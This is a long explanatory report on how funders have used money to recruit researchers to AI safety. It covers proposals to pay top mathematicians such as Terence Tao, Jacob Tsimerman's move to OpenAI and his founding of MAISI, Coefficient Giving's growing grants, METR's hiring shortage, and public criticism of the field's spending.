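In an online discussion in 2021, somebody asked Yudkowsky what he thought of hiring Tao. He replied that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up" wanting to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky had asked about trying something like this, his advisers had told him that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that offering money hadn't worked particularly well with university professors either. Another commenter answered that experience with ordinary professors says little about someone as exceptional as Tao, and that with so much money available the idea was worth testing. A third said it wasn't clear whether Tao had ever turned anyone down or people had just assumed he would.

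In June 2022 P., a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, asked whether anyone had simply written to Terence Tao. P. knew of no one who had, so he or she posted a draft email and gave other users until 23 June to object. The draft told Tao that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said on a podcast that he would want Tao on a safety team once human-level AI was close. P. moved on to other targets after hearing that someone with a much better chance would soon approach Tao. Whether or not anyone did, Tao didn't change careers. OpenAI (2026) still listed him as a UCLA professor in March 2026, when he spoke alongside its chief research officer.

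Colbourn (2023) made the most detailed proposal in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggesting about $5 million each for a year's work. He would invite Fields medallists, or anyone whom a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on their "dream team". Invitees would start with a two-week retreat, and those who showed interest would get offers for longer periods. Unlike prize money, the pay wouldn't depend on results. Colbourn was also willing to compensate employers, for example by giving UCLA $5 million and Terence Tao $10 million.

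If a US nonprofit paid the $5 million as salary, it would owe another $840,000 in excise tax. The total of $5.84 million would pay 11 researchers $500,000 each for a year.

Colbourn was about to publish in November 2022 when FTX collapsed, and it seemed inappropriate to talk about spending so much. By the time he published, in March 2023, he thought a global moratorium on advanced AI was more urgent. He had also spent a long time privately contacting people and organisations who might run the fellowship, but none took it on.

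### Can money buy a mathematician's interest?

The advisers could mean that top mathematicians would refuse the money, or that they would take it but do little of value because they were thinking about other things. Donors can test for refusal by making an offer, which costs almost nothing if the person says no. To find out whether someone would do good work on a problem they find dull, donors would have to pay them for the year.

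Some very good mathematicians have accepted offers from industry. A commenter on P.'s thread mentioned Abhinav Kumar, who co-wrote the solution to a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions and left a post at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had recruited four Fields medallists. But Colbourn noted that all four continued to work on subjects very close to their earlier research, which fits what Yudkowsky's advisers said. The alignment proposal would require mathematicians to change fields.

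Colbourn suspected that many people who say money doesn't motivate them have thought only about spending it on themselves. Tao could use $5 million to fund scholarships or found an institute. This is a decent answer to the worry that he would refuse the offer, but it does little to address the other worry, because the money would give him no more reason to find alignment interesting.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is a more encouraging example. He had said that he might work on alignment for a year, but that he would need a technical problem that grabbed him. A commenter on P.'s thread put his price at $500,000, a tenth of what Colbourn had in mind. In 2022 Aaronson announced that he would spend a year on alignment at OpenAI. It seemed to Colbourn that a serious offer had been enough, after readers of Aaronson's blog asked him directly what would persuade him. But Aaronson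 had known about the problem for years, so he was much easier to recruit than a mathematician who had never thought about it.

Another commenter suggested paying Tao $50,000 just to discuss the subject. For the price of one of Colbourn's fellowships, a donor could buy a hundred such meetings with different people. P. also had a list of about a hundred names in mind, reasoning that somebody would say yes even if Tao didn't. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of getting at least one would be 63 per cent. That is probably too optimistic, because people on the list might all refuse for the same reason, such as finding nothing in the field for a mathematician to do.

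### Were there any problems for them to solve?

According to a commenter who had asked, someone at MIRI thought in 2021 that AI safety had no good, well-defined mathematical questions for an outsider to work on. A huge offer might make Terence Tao suspect that interesting questions existed, but it probably wouldn't be enough to make him change his focus.

This objection is weaker now. *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 small projects that ARIA, a British government research funder, is backing with up to £500,000 each. One tries to formalise the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is roughly how to get an AI system to report what it knows. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. It treats finding the right questions as part of the job. Cryptographers turned vague ideas about secrecy into precise definitions and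 then built systems that met them. RESI's founders hope to do the same for safety, and expect that impossibility proofs will sometimes show that they need to restate the problem.

Many mathematicians enjoy mathematics mainly because they like solving problems, and they may find it frustrating to work in a field where the problems still need to be defined. Even a well-defined question can have little to do with how real AI systems behave. ARIA's projects show that researchers can now write fundable proposals in this area, but not that the resulting theorems will make any AI system safer.

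### Would the talent transfer?

Yudkowsky had a harsher objection, which Colbourn quotes. He wrote that "you cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great alignment work. By "legible" he meant that outsiders can easily recognise their achievements. Such people have proved themselves in fields where everyone can soon tell a good result from a bad one. He thought they couldn't tell the difference in alignment, and that funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything himself, which he didn't have the stamina to do.

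Colbourn replied that past achievement is an imperfect guide but still the best available, though he conceded that Michael Jordan never became a top baseball player. He would also let existing alignment experts choose the recruits. That helps with picking people, but Yudkowsky was mostly worried about judging their work afterwards, and a panel would find that just as hard as he did. Colbourn's two-week retreat would show who was interested, and perhaps who learned quickly, but it would be too short to show whether a research direction is any good.

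Colbourn himself saw a significant risk that the recruits would accidentally speed up AI progress. A mathematician who worked out why neural networks learn so well might help companies build more powerful ones before anybody knew how to control them. This danger grows with the recruit's ability, so it is greatest when a donor hires the best mathematician in the world.

### Would the sums look outrageous?

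The objections so far are about whether the money would achieve anything. Colbourn also worried about how the offer would look, because the sums might be "too outrageous to fly in academic circles". He feared that if a lone cryptocurrency millionaire made the offer, academics would dismiss the donor as a crackpot and think less of AI safety. He was therefore cautious about sharing the idea widely, and he wanted respected universities to present it as a prestigious fellowship.

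People on P.'s thread had a similar fear about the email, which didn't mention a sum. One commenter found the draft pushy. Another pointed out that cranks constantly post on Tao's blog to tell him he is wasting his time, and that he sensibly ignores them. A third thought every clumsy approach would make Tao and people like him less patient with the subject. These worries are also about how the field looks, but a better letter or an introduction from a colleague would deal with most of them at no cost.

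Fear of public criticism doesn't seem to be why the $5 million fellowship never went ahead. The FTX scandal delayed Colbourn's post by less than five months, and he attributed the failure of his private inquiries to a lack of interest, without mentioning any fear of bad press. The sum would probably shock people less now that the press has reported nine-figure pay packages at AI companies. Mathematicians might still resent a colleague earning $5 million for a year's leave, but no donor has tried it.

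### A Fields medallist volunteers

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received the Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 and announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he considered safety the most important question of our time and thought he could best work on it inside a lab. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

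The joke may be unfair to Tsimerman, who has built his career on applying tools from one area of mathematics to another. *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (Qubit, 2026) gives the example of his using an idea from logic to make progress in algebraic geometry. But other mathematicians could check his proofs, and he won't always have that help in AI safety. Qubit also reports his view that people working on safety currently ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays good for long enough. He would prefer strict procedures that prevent a model from taking certain actions until other conditions hold, though he admits this is much easier said than done.

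He was interested in the problem well before the job offer became public. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper cataloguing ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he had shifted his research towards safety by the time of the medal. He had also stopped taking graduate students, because he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. A person who expects this gives up less by leaving mathematics, so donors may find other mathematicians easier to recruit than in 2021. If he is right, though, the ability to prove hard theorems will soon be less scarce, and donors shouldn't pay millions for it on long contracts.

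He didn't give money as a reason for joining OpenAI. As a graduate student he interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, but preferred research because it was freer. *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a profile of him in Globes, says that AI companies can offer pay that is hard to imagine, but that people who cared mainly about money wouldn't have become mathematicians. This is weak evidence, since few people tell a reporter that they took a job for the money. Without knowing what OpenAI offered him, outsiders can't tell how much the pay mattered.

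Salary alone can understate what a company pays a mathematician. Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for Axiom, a company that builds AI tools for checking proofs. He says in Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* that his salary is similar to his university pay but that he also has shares in the company, which reached a valuation of $1.6 billion in 2026.

Tsimerman's plan changed within weeks. In September he and Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Accounts differ on whether Tsimerman had started at OpenAI by then. Hemmadi (2026) wrote in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he took leave from Toronto to work there, while Jackson says in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview from November,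 that he founded the institute instead. He can have spent at most about seven weeks at the company. MAISI will work with OpenAI and other labs but doesn't belong to any of them.

Coefficient was expanding more widely at the time. In September of that year, Coefficient Giving reported that it had approved an initial $10 million 12 days after its first conversation about the institute. MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027, to learn from and work with people who build advanced AI. Jackson's description of the intake also includes computer scientists and physicists. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, participants will hold seminars and form working groups as a university department would, but will skip peer review when it would slow them down. Tsimerman told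 Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable in that position. The person at MIRI who saw no clear questions in 2021 described much the same situation, but Tsimerman considers it a reason to bring mathematicians in.

MAISI's first semester has not started, so it has no research to judge yet. Tsimerman has continued to make the case in public. At the end of November, he wrote in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) that mathematics is critical to understanding the theory behind a technology precisely and rigorously. Ambrogioni joked about whether a mathematician suited the OpenAI job, not about the mathematician's pay.

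### An institute or a star?

Tsimerman's case doesn't test Colbourn's proposal, because Tsimerman was already worried about AI and didn't need a donor to interest him. Funding him was closer to what Yudkowsky said MIRI would do if Tao showed up. The case does support Colbourn's point that money can appeal to mathematicians as a way to pursue their own goals, since Coefficient's grant paid for an institute that Tsimerman wanted to create. The OpenAI job was also a serious alternative, and a funder that had taken six months to decide might have lost him to it.

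Neither Coefficient's announcement nor the press reports of the launch state what MAISI's participants will earn. If the institute spent the whole $10 million on 30 people for one semester, it would have about $333,000 for each, but that would also have to cover travel, offices and staff, so their actual pay must be lower. Two other organisations that hire people for mathematical work on alignment provide a rough comparison. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* advertises salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most people, and PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered $6,000 to $15,000 for six weeks.

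| Offer | Length | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Colbourn's suggestion for Tao | One year | $10 million, plus $5 million to UCLA |
| Colbourn's standard offer | One year | $5 million |
| Aaronson's reported price | One year | $500,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | Permanent job | $150,000–$400,000 a year |
| PIBBSS residency | Six weeks | $6,000–$15,000 |
| MAISI | One semester | Unknown, less than $333,000 |

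At the Alignment Research Center's rates, paying 30 people for five months would cost between $1.9 million and $5 million. MAISI could therefore pay well by academic standards and still have half its grant left for other expenses.

The same $10 million would pay for two of Colbourn's fellows for a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 30 visitors has a 2 per cent chance of producing an important result. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 45 per cent. To match that, each of the two stars would need a 26 per cent chance, 13 times that of a visitor. Someone who believes that researchers differ a hundredfold in output might think Tao has that chance, and he would also have a full year instead of a semester. But a donor can't know in advance which star will adapt to a new field, and doesn't have to guess when funding 30 people. The institute also gets some of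 the benefit of a star, because Tsimerman's medal should help it attract the other mathematicians.

Much of an institute's value depends on how many visitors keep working on safety after they go home. The median respondent in the 2018 survey valued a permanent recruit at $2.5 million. At that value, four permanent recruits out of 30 visitors would justify the $10 million even if the semester itself produced nothing. The Alignment Research Center expects to offer full-time jobs to between a third and a half of its visiting researchers, and the same share of MAISI's visitors would be 10 to 15 people. MAISI's rate will probably be lower because its visitors have faculty jobs to return to.

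## How have funders' policies on pay changed?

The first donors to AI safety mostly came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that admired people for living cheaply. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, promised to live on about £20,000 a year and donate the rest of his income. Funders in those years seldom wrote salary policies, and probably didn't need to, because applicants expected to earn little. Even in the late 2010s, senior staff at American EA organisations earned no more than about $180,000.

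OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, paid far more from the start. Its 2016 tax return shows that it paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million, more than three times what MIRI paid Yudkowsky in 2024. Ian Goodfellow received over $800,000, although he joined partway through the year. Sutskever said he had turned down offers of several times as much.

Despite those salaries, the largest funder in the field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed in 2017 to give OpenAI $30 million over three years, mainly to gain some influence over how it handled safety. Two years later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It could then offer shares as well as salaries. High pay had helped the new nonprofit recruit some of the world's best researchers within a year, but OpenAI became one of the companies that safety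 nonprofits now compete with. Pay probably had little to do with that change, since the cost of computing alone gave OpenAI a strong reason to look for investors.

### The boom and the crash

In 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes and were spending roughly 1 per cent of it a year. Donors could therefore afford higher salaries, and some forum writers began to ask for them, but a commenter on Todd's post called very high salaries a "huge PR risk".

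Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, across several causes.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the movement and advised the fund, wrote about the risks of this abundance in May 2022. He worried that careless spending could do harm, but also that good projects would never start if funders were too cautious, and he called for "judicious ambition". His view differed from Ord's frugality because it treated unspent money as a possible mistake. It didn't settle how much to pay anyone, so an employer could have cited it for or against hiring the $500,000 candidate.

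FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned within days. Nonprofits that had counted on its promised grants were left short of money, and Transformer notes that some grants already paid were clawed back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $26.8 million. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its work on long-term risks, including AI, until January 2023.

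One forum user later recalled that many people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations during the boom. When FTX's money vanished a few months later, funding returned to roughly its old level, but more people were competing for it. The user guessed that perhaps hundreds had made hard-to-reverse career decisions that they would regret without FTX's money.

High salaries make a crash like this more dangerous for an employer. After losing its donor, a nonprofit with $1.5 million in reserve can pay ten researchers for a year if each earns $150,000, but for less than four months if each earns $500,000.

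The crash seems to have cut budgets more than salaries. In Kidd's data, the most common pay in 2023 was still about $178,000, and MIRI roughly tripled Yudkowsky's pay that year. Donors had become warier of large promises, but they had not returned to the earlier expectation that people would live on £20,000.

### Coefficient asks for bigger budgets

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of the previous year. (Manifund's higher total of $409 million for 2025 probably covers more kinds of AI work.)

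Oehlsen's September 2026 post is the clearest statement on pay from a large funder in the field, but it is brief. She gave two examples of how grantees could spend more, higher salaries and computing power, but no target or upper limit for salaries. She also said that not every organisation should grow and that Coefficient would keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones. A grantee that asks for $500,000 salaries can therefore expect Coefficient to consider the request sympathetically, but it still has to persuade a grantmaker that the team deserves the money.

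The policy can't explain every recent rise in pay. METR increased its advertised range months before Oehlsen published her post. Coefficient may have been privately encouraging its own grantees to raise pay well before September, since Oehlsen described changes made over the previous year and a half. But Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Longview among METR's donors, and doesn't list Coefficient. METR therefore seems to have concluded by itself that it needed to pay more.

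The grants have grown. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Redwood is to get more than $70 million over two years, or over $35 million a year, about twelve times what it spent in 2024. The press reported a $36 million grant, which may be the first year's share. Epoch AI's renewal is $68 million over three years, or about $22.7 million a year, the same as the grant on its donor list.

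At $500,000 each, Redwood's funding would pay for 70 researchers a year, but some of it will go on computing power and other costs. Coefficient hasn't said how much of any of these grants is for salaries. Its total commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years, and nobody has reported pay rising by nearly that much, so most of the new money must be paying for things other than raises, such as more staff and new organisations.

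Oehlsen gave two main reasons for the hurry. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. She thinks this has become more likely, based on rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the labs' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. If she is right, a nonprofit that saves $350,000 by hiring the cheaper candidate has little time to find a better use for the money. She is uncertain about the dates, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer to arrive.

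Her other reason is that Coefficient expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she argues that money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. This is a good argument for hiring early but a weaker one for paying more, because higher salaries alone raise a nonprofit's costs without helping it do more when the new donors arrive. It supports higher pay only where the extra money attracts or keeps people the organisation would otherwise not have.

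Coefficient is also looking for people to start new organisations. Oehlsen thinks many staff at frontier labs could do more good by doing this. Her colleague Ryan Fugate leads Project Tailwind, which finds and funds founders. A lab employee who starts a nonprofit gives up the same shares as one who joins METR, so founders' pay will probably test the policy too.

### Waiting for Anthropic's money

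The donors Coefficient has in mind include people made rich by the labs. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the seven co-founders' charitable pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the same pledge at $112 billion.

Nonprofits shouldn't base salaries on that figure. The following week, the shares fell below their offer price and the company was worth a little over $1 trillion, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. At $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion. The pledges are also voluntary, so the founders can withdraw them. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

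Much of the money will go to other causes. KSL quotes Peter Singer's hope that it will help people in extreme poverty, and charities that give cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing to receive some of it. But even a small share would be a large sum for AI safety. If the founders gave a tenth of $75 billion to the field over ten years, it would receive $750 million a year, about three-quarters of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

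The comparison with FTX has limits. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and started much of the forum's discussion of the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI boom ended. Nonprofits would therefore keep grants they had already received, but any that had raised salaries in expectation of the next grant would be in much the same trouble as grantees were in 2022. Multi-year grants like Epoch AI's give an employer some protection, because it knows how long it can afford its payroll.

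METR refuses funding from the AI companies it evaluates and from their employees, because its findings would be less credible if either paid its salaries. If other nonprofits use gifts from Anthropic staff to offer higher pay, METR may have to find money elsewhere to match it.

### When funders pay more than their grantees

Funders also affect nonprofit pay through what they pay their own staff. An economist questioned on the EA Forum whether Coefficient and GiveWell should pay more than their peers in the social sector, since this may draw people away from other useful organisations. A former chief economist of IDinsight, a development research group, replied that funders pay more than their grantees almost everywhere. The commenter, who is also on the board of the think tank Rethink Priorities, had seen a steady flow of the best staff leave both organisations for funders, including GiveWell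 and Coefficient.

The board member said that foundations can pay more because their budgets rarely limit them, while nonprofits usually can't. The board member added that even nonprofits with enough money have to be careful, because Form 990 makes their top salaries public and high salaries deter donors.

Publicity can't be the whole explanation, since foundations also have to disclose their leaders' pay. Another commenter pointed out that the Bezos Family Foundation, which gives away about $150 million a year, was advertising for a president at $500,000 to $700,000. The foundation already has its money, so it doesn't have to worry, as a nonprofit that relies on donors would, that a donor might object to that figure. Coefficient may be even less exposed, if Kidd was right about its separate company.

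Public filings are probably less of an obstacle in AI safety than at IDinsight, because the main donor is encouraging higher salaries. METR publishes its pay range in its job advertisements and has still raised plenty of money.

The board member, who has worked on both sides of grantmaking, thinks giving money away is easier and more enjoyable than raising it, so funders shouldn't need to pay more to attract equally good people. Another commenter added that jobs at funders are more secure, and that a well-known funder looks better on a CV.

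A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the funder had begun offering modest severance pay to staff who leave voluntarily, so that high salaries wouldn't trap them. Several colleagues had left for lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits over the past year. Coefficient also regularly compares its pay with pay at other foundations and in jobs with similar responsibility. The grantmaker, who had passed up or donated a little over half of that year's income, thought higher pay in the social sector was generally good. For example, it seemed to have reduced workplace harassment in animal advocacy, because employers with more applicants can more easily replace an employee who behaves badly.

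The severance pay is a sensible remedy for people who feel stuck, but comparing salaries with other foundations does nothing to close the gap between funders and grantees. FAR.AI's comparison with similar nonprofits has the same weakness, but the funders' comparison keeps pay high. The board member had heard friends at several funders defend their pay by comparing it with other foundations', and doubted that anyone could now coordinate a change across the sector.

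The economist suggested that Coefficient and GiveWell publish figures on the jobs and salaries their staff had before joining and after leaving. If most recruits would otherwise have worked at a bank or technology company, high pay is bringing people into the sector. If most would have worked at a grantee for less, donors are paying extra to move them from one useful job to another. Coefficient could collect most of this data in a staff survey.

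Some people leave funders for research organizations. Ajeya Cotra, for example, was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy and now does research at METR. The pay gap between funders and grantees may well be smaller in AI safety than in global development, or even reversed for technical staff, since METR pays much more than most grantees.

### Too few people to give the money away

A funder has a reason to pay its grantmakers well. In spring 2026 Coefficient told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one person fewer, that money would usually stay unspent for another year. If, for illustration, money does 10 per cent less good when it arrives a year late, leaving the job empty would lose as much good as $3 million to $10 million in grants would do, which is far more than any likely salary.

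That sum assumes the grantmaker wouldn't otherwise have been doing something nearly as valuable. If Coefficient hired the director of a good research group, it would have to subtract the damage to the group. The board member complains that funders don't think carefully about this subtraction.

The growth of Coefficient's technical AI safety team is some evidence that more grantmakers lead to more grants. The team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025, while its staff tripled. One of its grantmakers thought the good done by each dollar had stayed about the same, but he was judging his own team's work, and it is too early to see the results of most of those grants. He also estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants in late 2025. In May 2026 Coefficient extended an application deadline because too few people had applied,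 and it says it often hires fewer people than it planned.

The shortage puzzled one commenter, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He could immediately name five organisations, including METR, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The fund brings in temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two distributing millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop doing it.

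A Coefficient manager answered that a good organisation can have room for more money for several reasons. It may be looking for other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient, or its next project may be worthwhile but below Coefficient's standard. Some organisations are waiting in the queue. He also said that the new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and people to start work on them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

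People in the thread also discussed whether Coefficient was too selective. The commenter had heard that it needed people with about six years' experience. The manager disagreed and named four colleagues who had joined early in their careers, some straight from university. Somebody else pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. If Coefficient rejects most applicants, higher salaries will help only if they attract people it would accept.

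Smaller funders face a different problem with pay. Someone familiar with hiring at the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that makes many small grants, said that very few competent people want to make grants full-time. Part-timers take as long to assess as full-time staff, do perhaps a quarter of the work and leave sooner. He added that highly competitive salaries were hard to offer because people in the nonprofit world always worry about self-dealing and corruption. That worry is understandable when highly paid staff also decide who else gets money.

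Donors may mind high pay less than employers think. One donor in the same discussion was nervous about charities that pay fully competitive wages, because their staff have more reason to exaggerate what they achieve, but he gave this concern only about 2 per cent of the weight in his decisions. He is only one donor. Someone who had worked at the Center for AI Policy said it had paid well below the private sector for essentially the same reason.

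### Has the money bought METR more staff?

METR is the best test of whether money is enough to attract talent, because it is well funded and pays near the top of the nonprofit range. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told *Business Insider* in August 2026 that METR was short of people, not funds. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays the interview in Chinese, she would ideally make the team many times larger and can already raise the money to do it. METR had 35 staff, even though it was advertising salaries of up to about $503,000.

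She has little reason to exaggerate, because saying that money isn't the problem makes it harder for a nonprofit leader to raise funds. METR's finances also support her claim. Business Standard reports that METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, more than eight times what it spent in 2024.

METR has grown slowly for an organisation with so much work waiting. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* counted 20 employees in March 2024, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person organisation in April 2026. By August 2026 it had 35 people, 75 per cent more than in March 2024.

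METR's workforce grew by about 17 per cent between April and August, and it raised its advertised pay by 12 to 14 per cent sometime that spring. Dividing the growth in staff by the rise in pay gives an elasticity above 1, much higher than the pessimistic guess of 0.1 on the forum. But the April headcount is a round number, some of the new staff may have accepted offers before the raise or moved from similar nonprofits, and METR was also becoming better known during those months.

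Barnes's remark is about what METR can get at roughly its present salaries, but METR could afford to pay more. If all 35 staff earned $788,000, twice the midpoint of its research range, the payroll would be about $28 million a year, and $71 million would cover it for two and a half years. If they all earned $1,965,000, the sum of average shares and a middling salary at OpenAI, this would cost about $69 million a year plus $7 million in excise tax, more than METR raised in those six months. METR can't match the labs' pay for everyone, but it could try much higher offers for a few people, or even double everyone's pay for a while, and nobody has shown that this would fail.

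METR's president, Chris Painter, expects regulation to help recruitment more than pay will. He told *Business Insider* that clear rules might persuade more people at AI companies to join METR, which can offer similar salaries but no shares. Researchers might well find the job more attractive if the law gave METR's findings some force. Neev Parikh, who works at METR, said the staff shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. He said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

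Some people have left labs for METR since the interview. Xataka reported in September that Joe Benton had just arrived from Anthropic, and also named Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. Their moves show that some lab researchers will accept a salary without shares. Neither METR nor the press has said what they earn or how much pay mattered to them. Both had already published safety research, so METR's gain was partly a loss for the labs' own safety teams.

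METR's other recruits may have added more to the field. In a forum exchange, someone who hires for METR said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining, and that METR tries not to pull people away from other good work. Another user replied that about half the names on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years. These claims could both be true, because a person can spend years looking for work in a field or doing small projects before getting a full-time job in it. If that describes most of METR's staff, its salaries have helped turn interested people into full-time researchers, which is roughly what a donor would want.

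Competition for people with the skills to audit AI companies is likely to increase. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that campaigners for independent audits already doubt that enough people have those skills. Illinois passed an auditing law in July 2026, and Massachusetts is considering a stricter one that would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If several new auditing organisations start hiring at once, they will compete with METR for many of the same people. In the short run, donors who offer more may mostly raise the pay of the few who are already qualified.

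## What have critics actually attacked?

Rosenfeld and others predicted that lavish spending would bring hostile headlines, and that donors and recruits would then leave. AI safety and effective altruism have had many hostile headlines since 2022, so we can see what the critics objected to and what happened next.

Critics who bring up money may object to the size of a salary, perks and property, the source of the money, or a conflict of interest. Hostile articles tend to mix these objections. One way to separate them is to ask whether the criticism would still apply if the staff had earned half as much. If so, lower pay wouldn't have prevented it.

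### A manor house near Oxford

The effective altruism movement's most embarrassing expense, leaving aside its ties to FTX, was Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford. Effective Ventures bought it in 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences, using about £15 million from Open Philanthropy. Most people heard about the purchase near the end of that year, just after FTX collapsed, and many were surprised that a movement known for frugal giving owned a stately home.

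Defenders of the purchase pointed out that a charity can resell a house, so they saw the real cost as the upkeep, any fall in the price, and what the money could have earned elsewhere. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the project, said he had been a little nervous about how it would look, but thought people should be guided more by what is good than by what looks good. Rosenfeld had advised nearly the opposite a few months earlier.

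The price of the manor house would have paid the $500,000 candidate for more than 35 years. Spending that much on salaries is arguably more wasteful, since nobody can resell a year of someone's work. But people need no explanation to react to a photograph of a manor house, while a researcher's salary is hard to judge without knowing what she could earn elsewhere.

Effective Ventures decided in 2024 to sell the house after hearing from its main donor. FTX's collapse had made money scarcer by then, so bad press was probably only part of the reason. Still, criticism of the house has had a clearer result than any other criticism of the field's spending, and halving every salary at Effective Ventures would not have prevented it.

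### Donor-funded staff in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and places the fellows. Scientific societies had already paid for fellows in Congress for decades. Critics objected that one billionaire's philanthropy was paying people who might help write the rules for AI, and that the philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that the fellows would draw attention to remote catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda.

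The story was about who paid the salaries, not how large they were. Fellows would have had the same access to lawmakers on half the money, and there would have been little to report if Congress had paid them twice as much from taxes. Horizon kept placing fellows afterwards. Some offices may have become warier of taking them, but nobody seems to have measured this.

A similar complaint appeared in 2025 about RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, an unnamed former Defense Department official accused RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, of deliberately placing people who shared his fears about AI in government and at its contractors. The article cites a 2017 talk in which Matheny told effective altruists that even fairly junior government jobs could be very influential. RAND replied that he values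 a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. Low pay wouldn't have answered this charge, and might have made it worse, because people who take a pay cut to work in government seem more committed to a cause.

### A salary as a reason to predict doom

Critics have based an argument on the size of one salary, the $599,970 that MIRI paid Yudkowsky in 2024. It came up in an EA Forum exchange that also concerned the financial motives of the founders of Mechanize, an AI company. One participant said that MIRI depends on the story that AI will probably kill everyone, and that if Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, announced that the risk was very low, donations would stop and both would lose their jobs. The critic didn't think their skills would be much use elsewhere.

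A former MIRI intern replied that neither salary was large. Soares earned about $235,000, and the intern had been paid at close to that rate despite being, by their own account, basically unproductive. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, started at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably received another $500,000 in shares. METR was offering up to $450,000 for senior research staff, so the intern thought $600,000 was reasonable for someone with 20 years' experience. If Mechanize succeeded, one of its founders would probably become a billionaire. The intern also doubted that MIRI's donors would leave. If Yudkowsky decided extinction was unlikely and worked on some subtler question about AI, he might even raise more, because his views would be closer to the mainstream.

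Another participant thought this reply showed how lucrative predicting doom had become, since few charities can pay an unproductive intern at a rate of over $200,000 a year. But they conceded that Yudkowsky had been making such predictions since his teens, long before it paid well.

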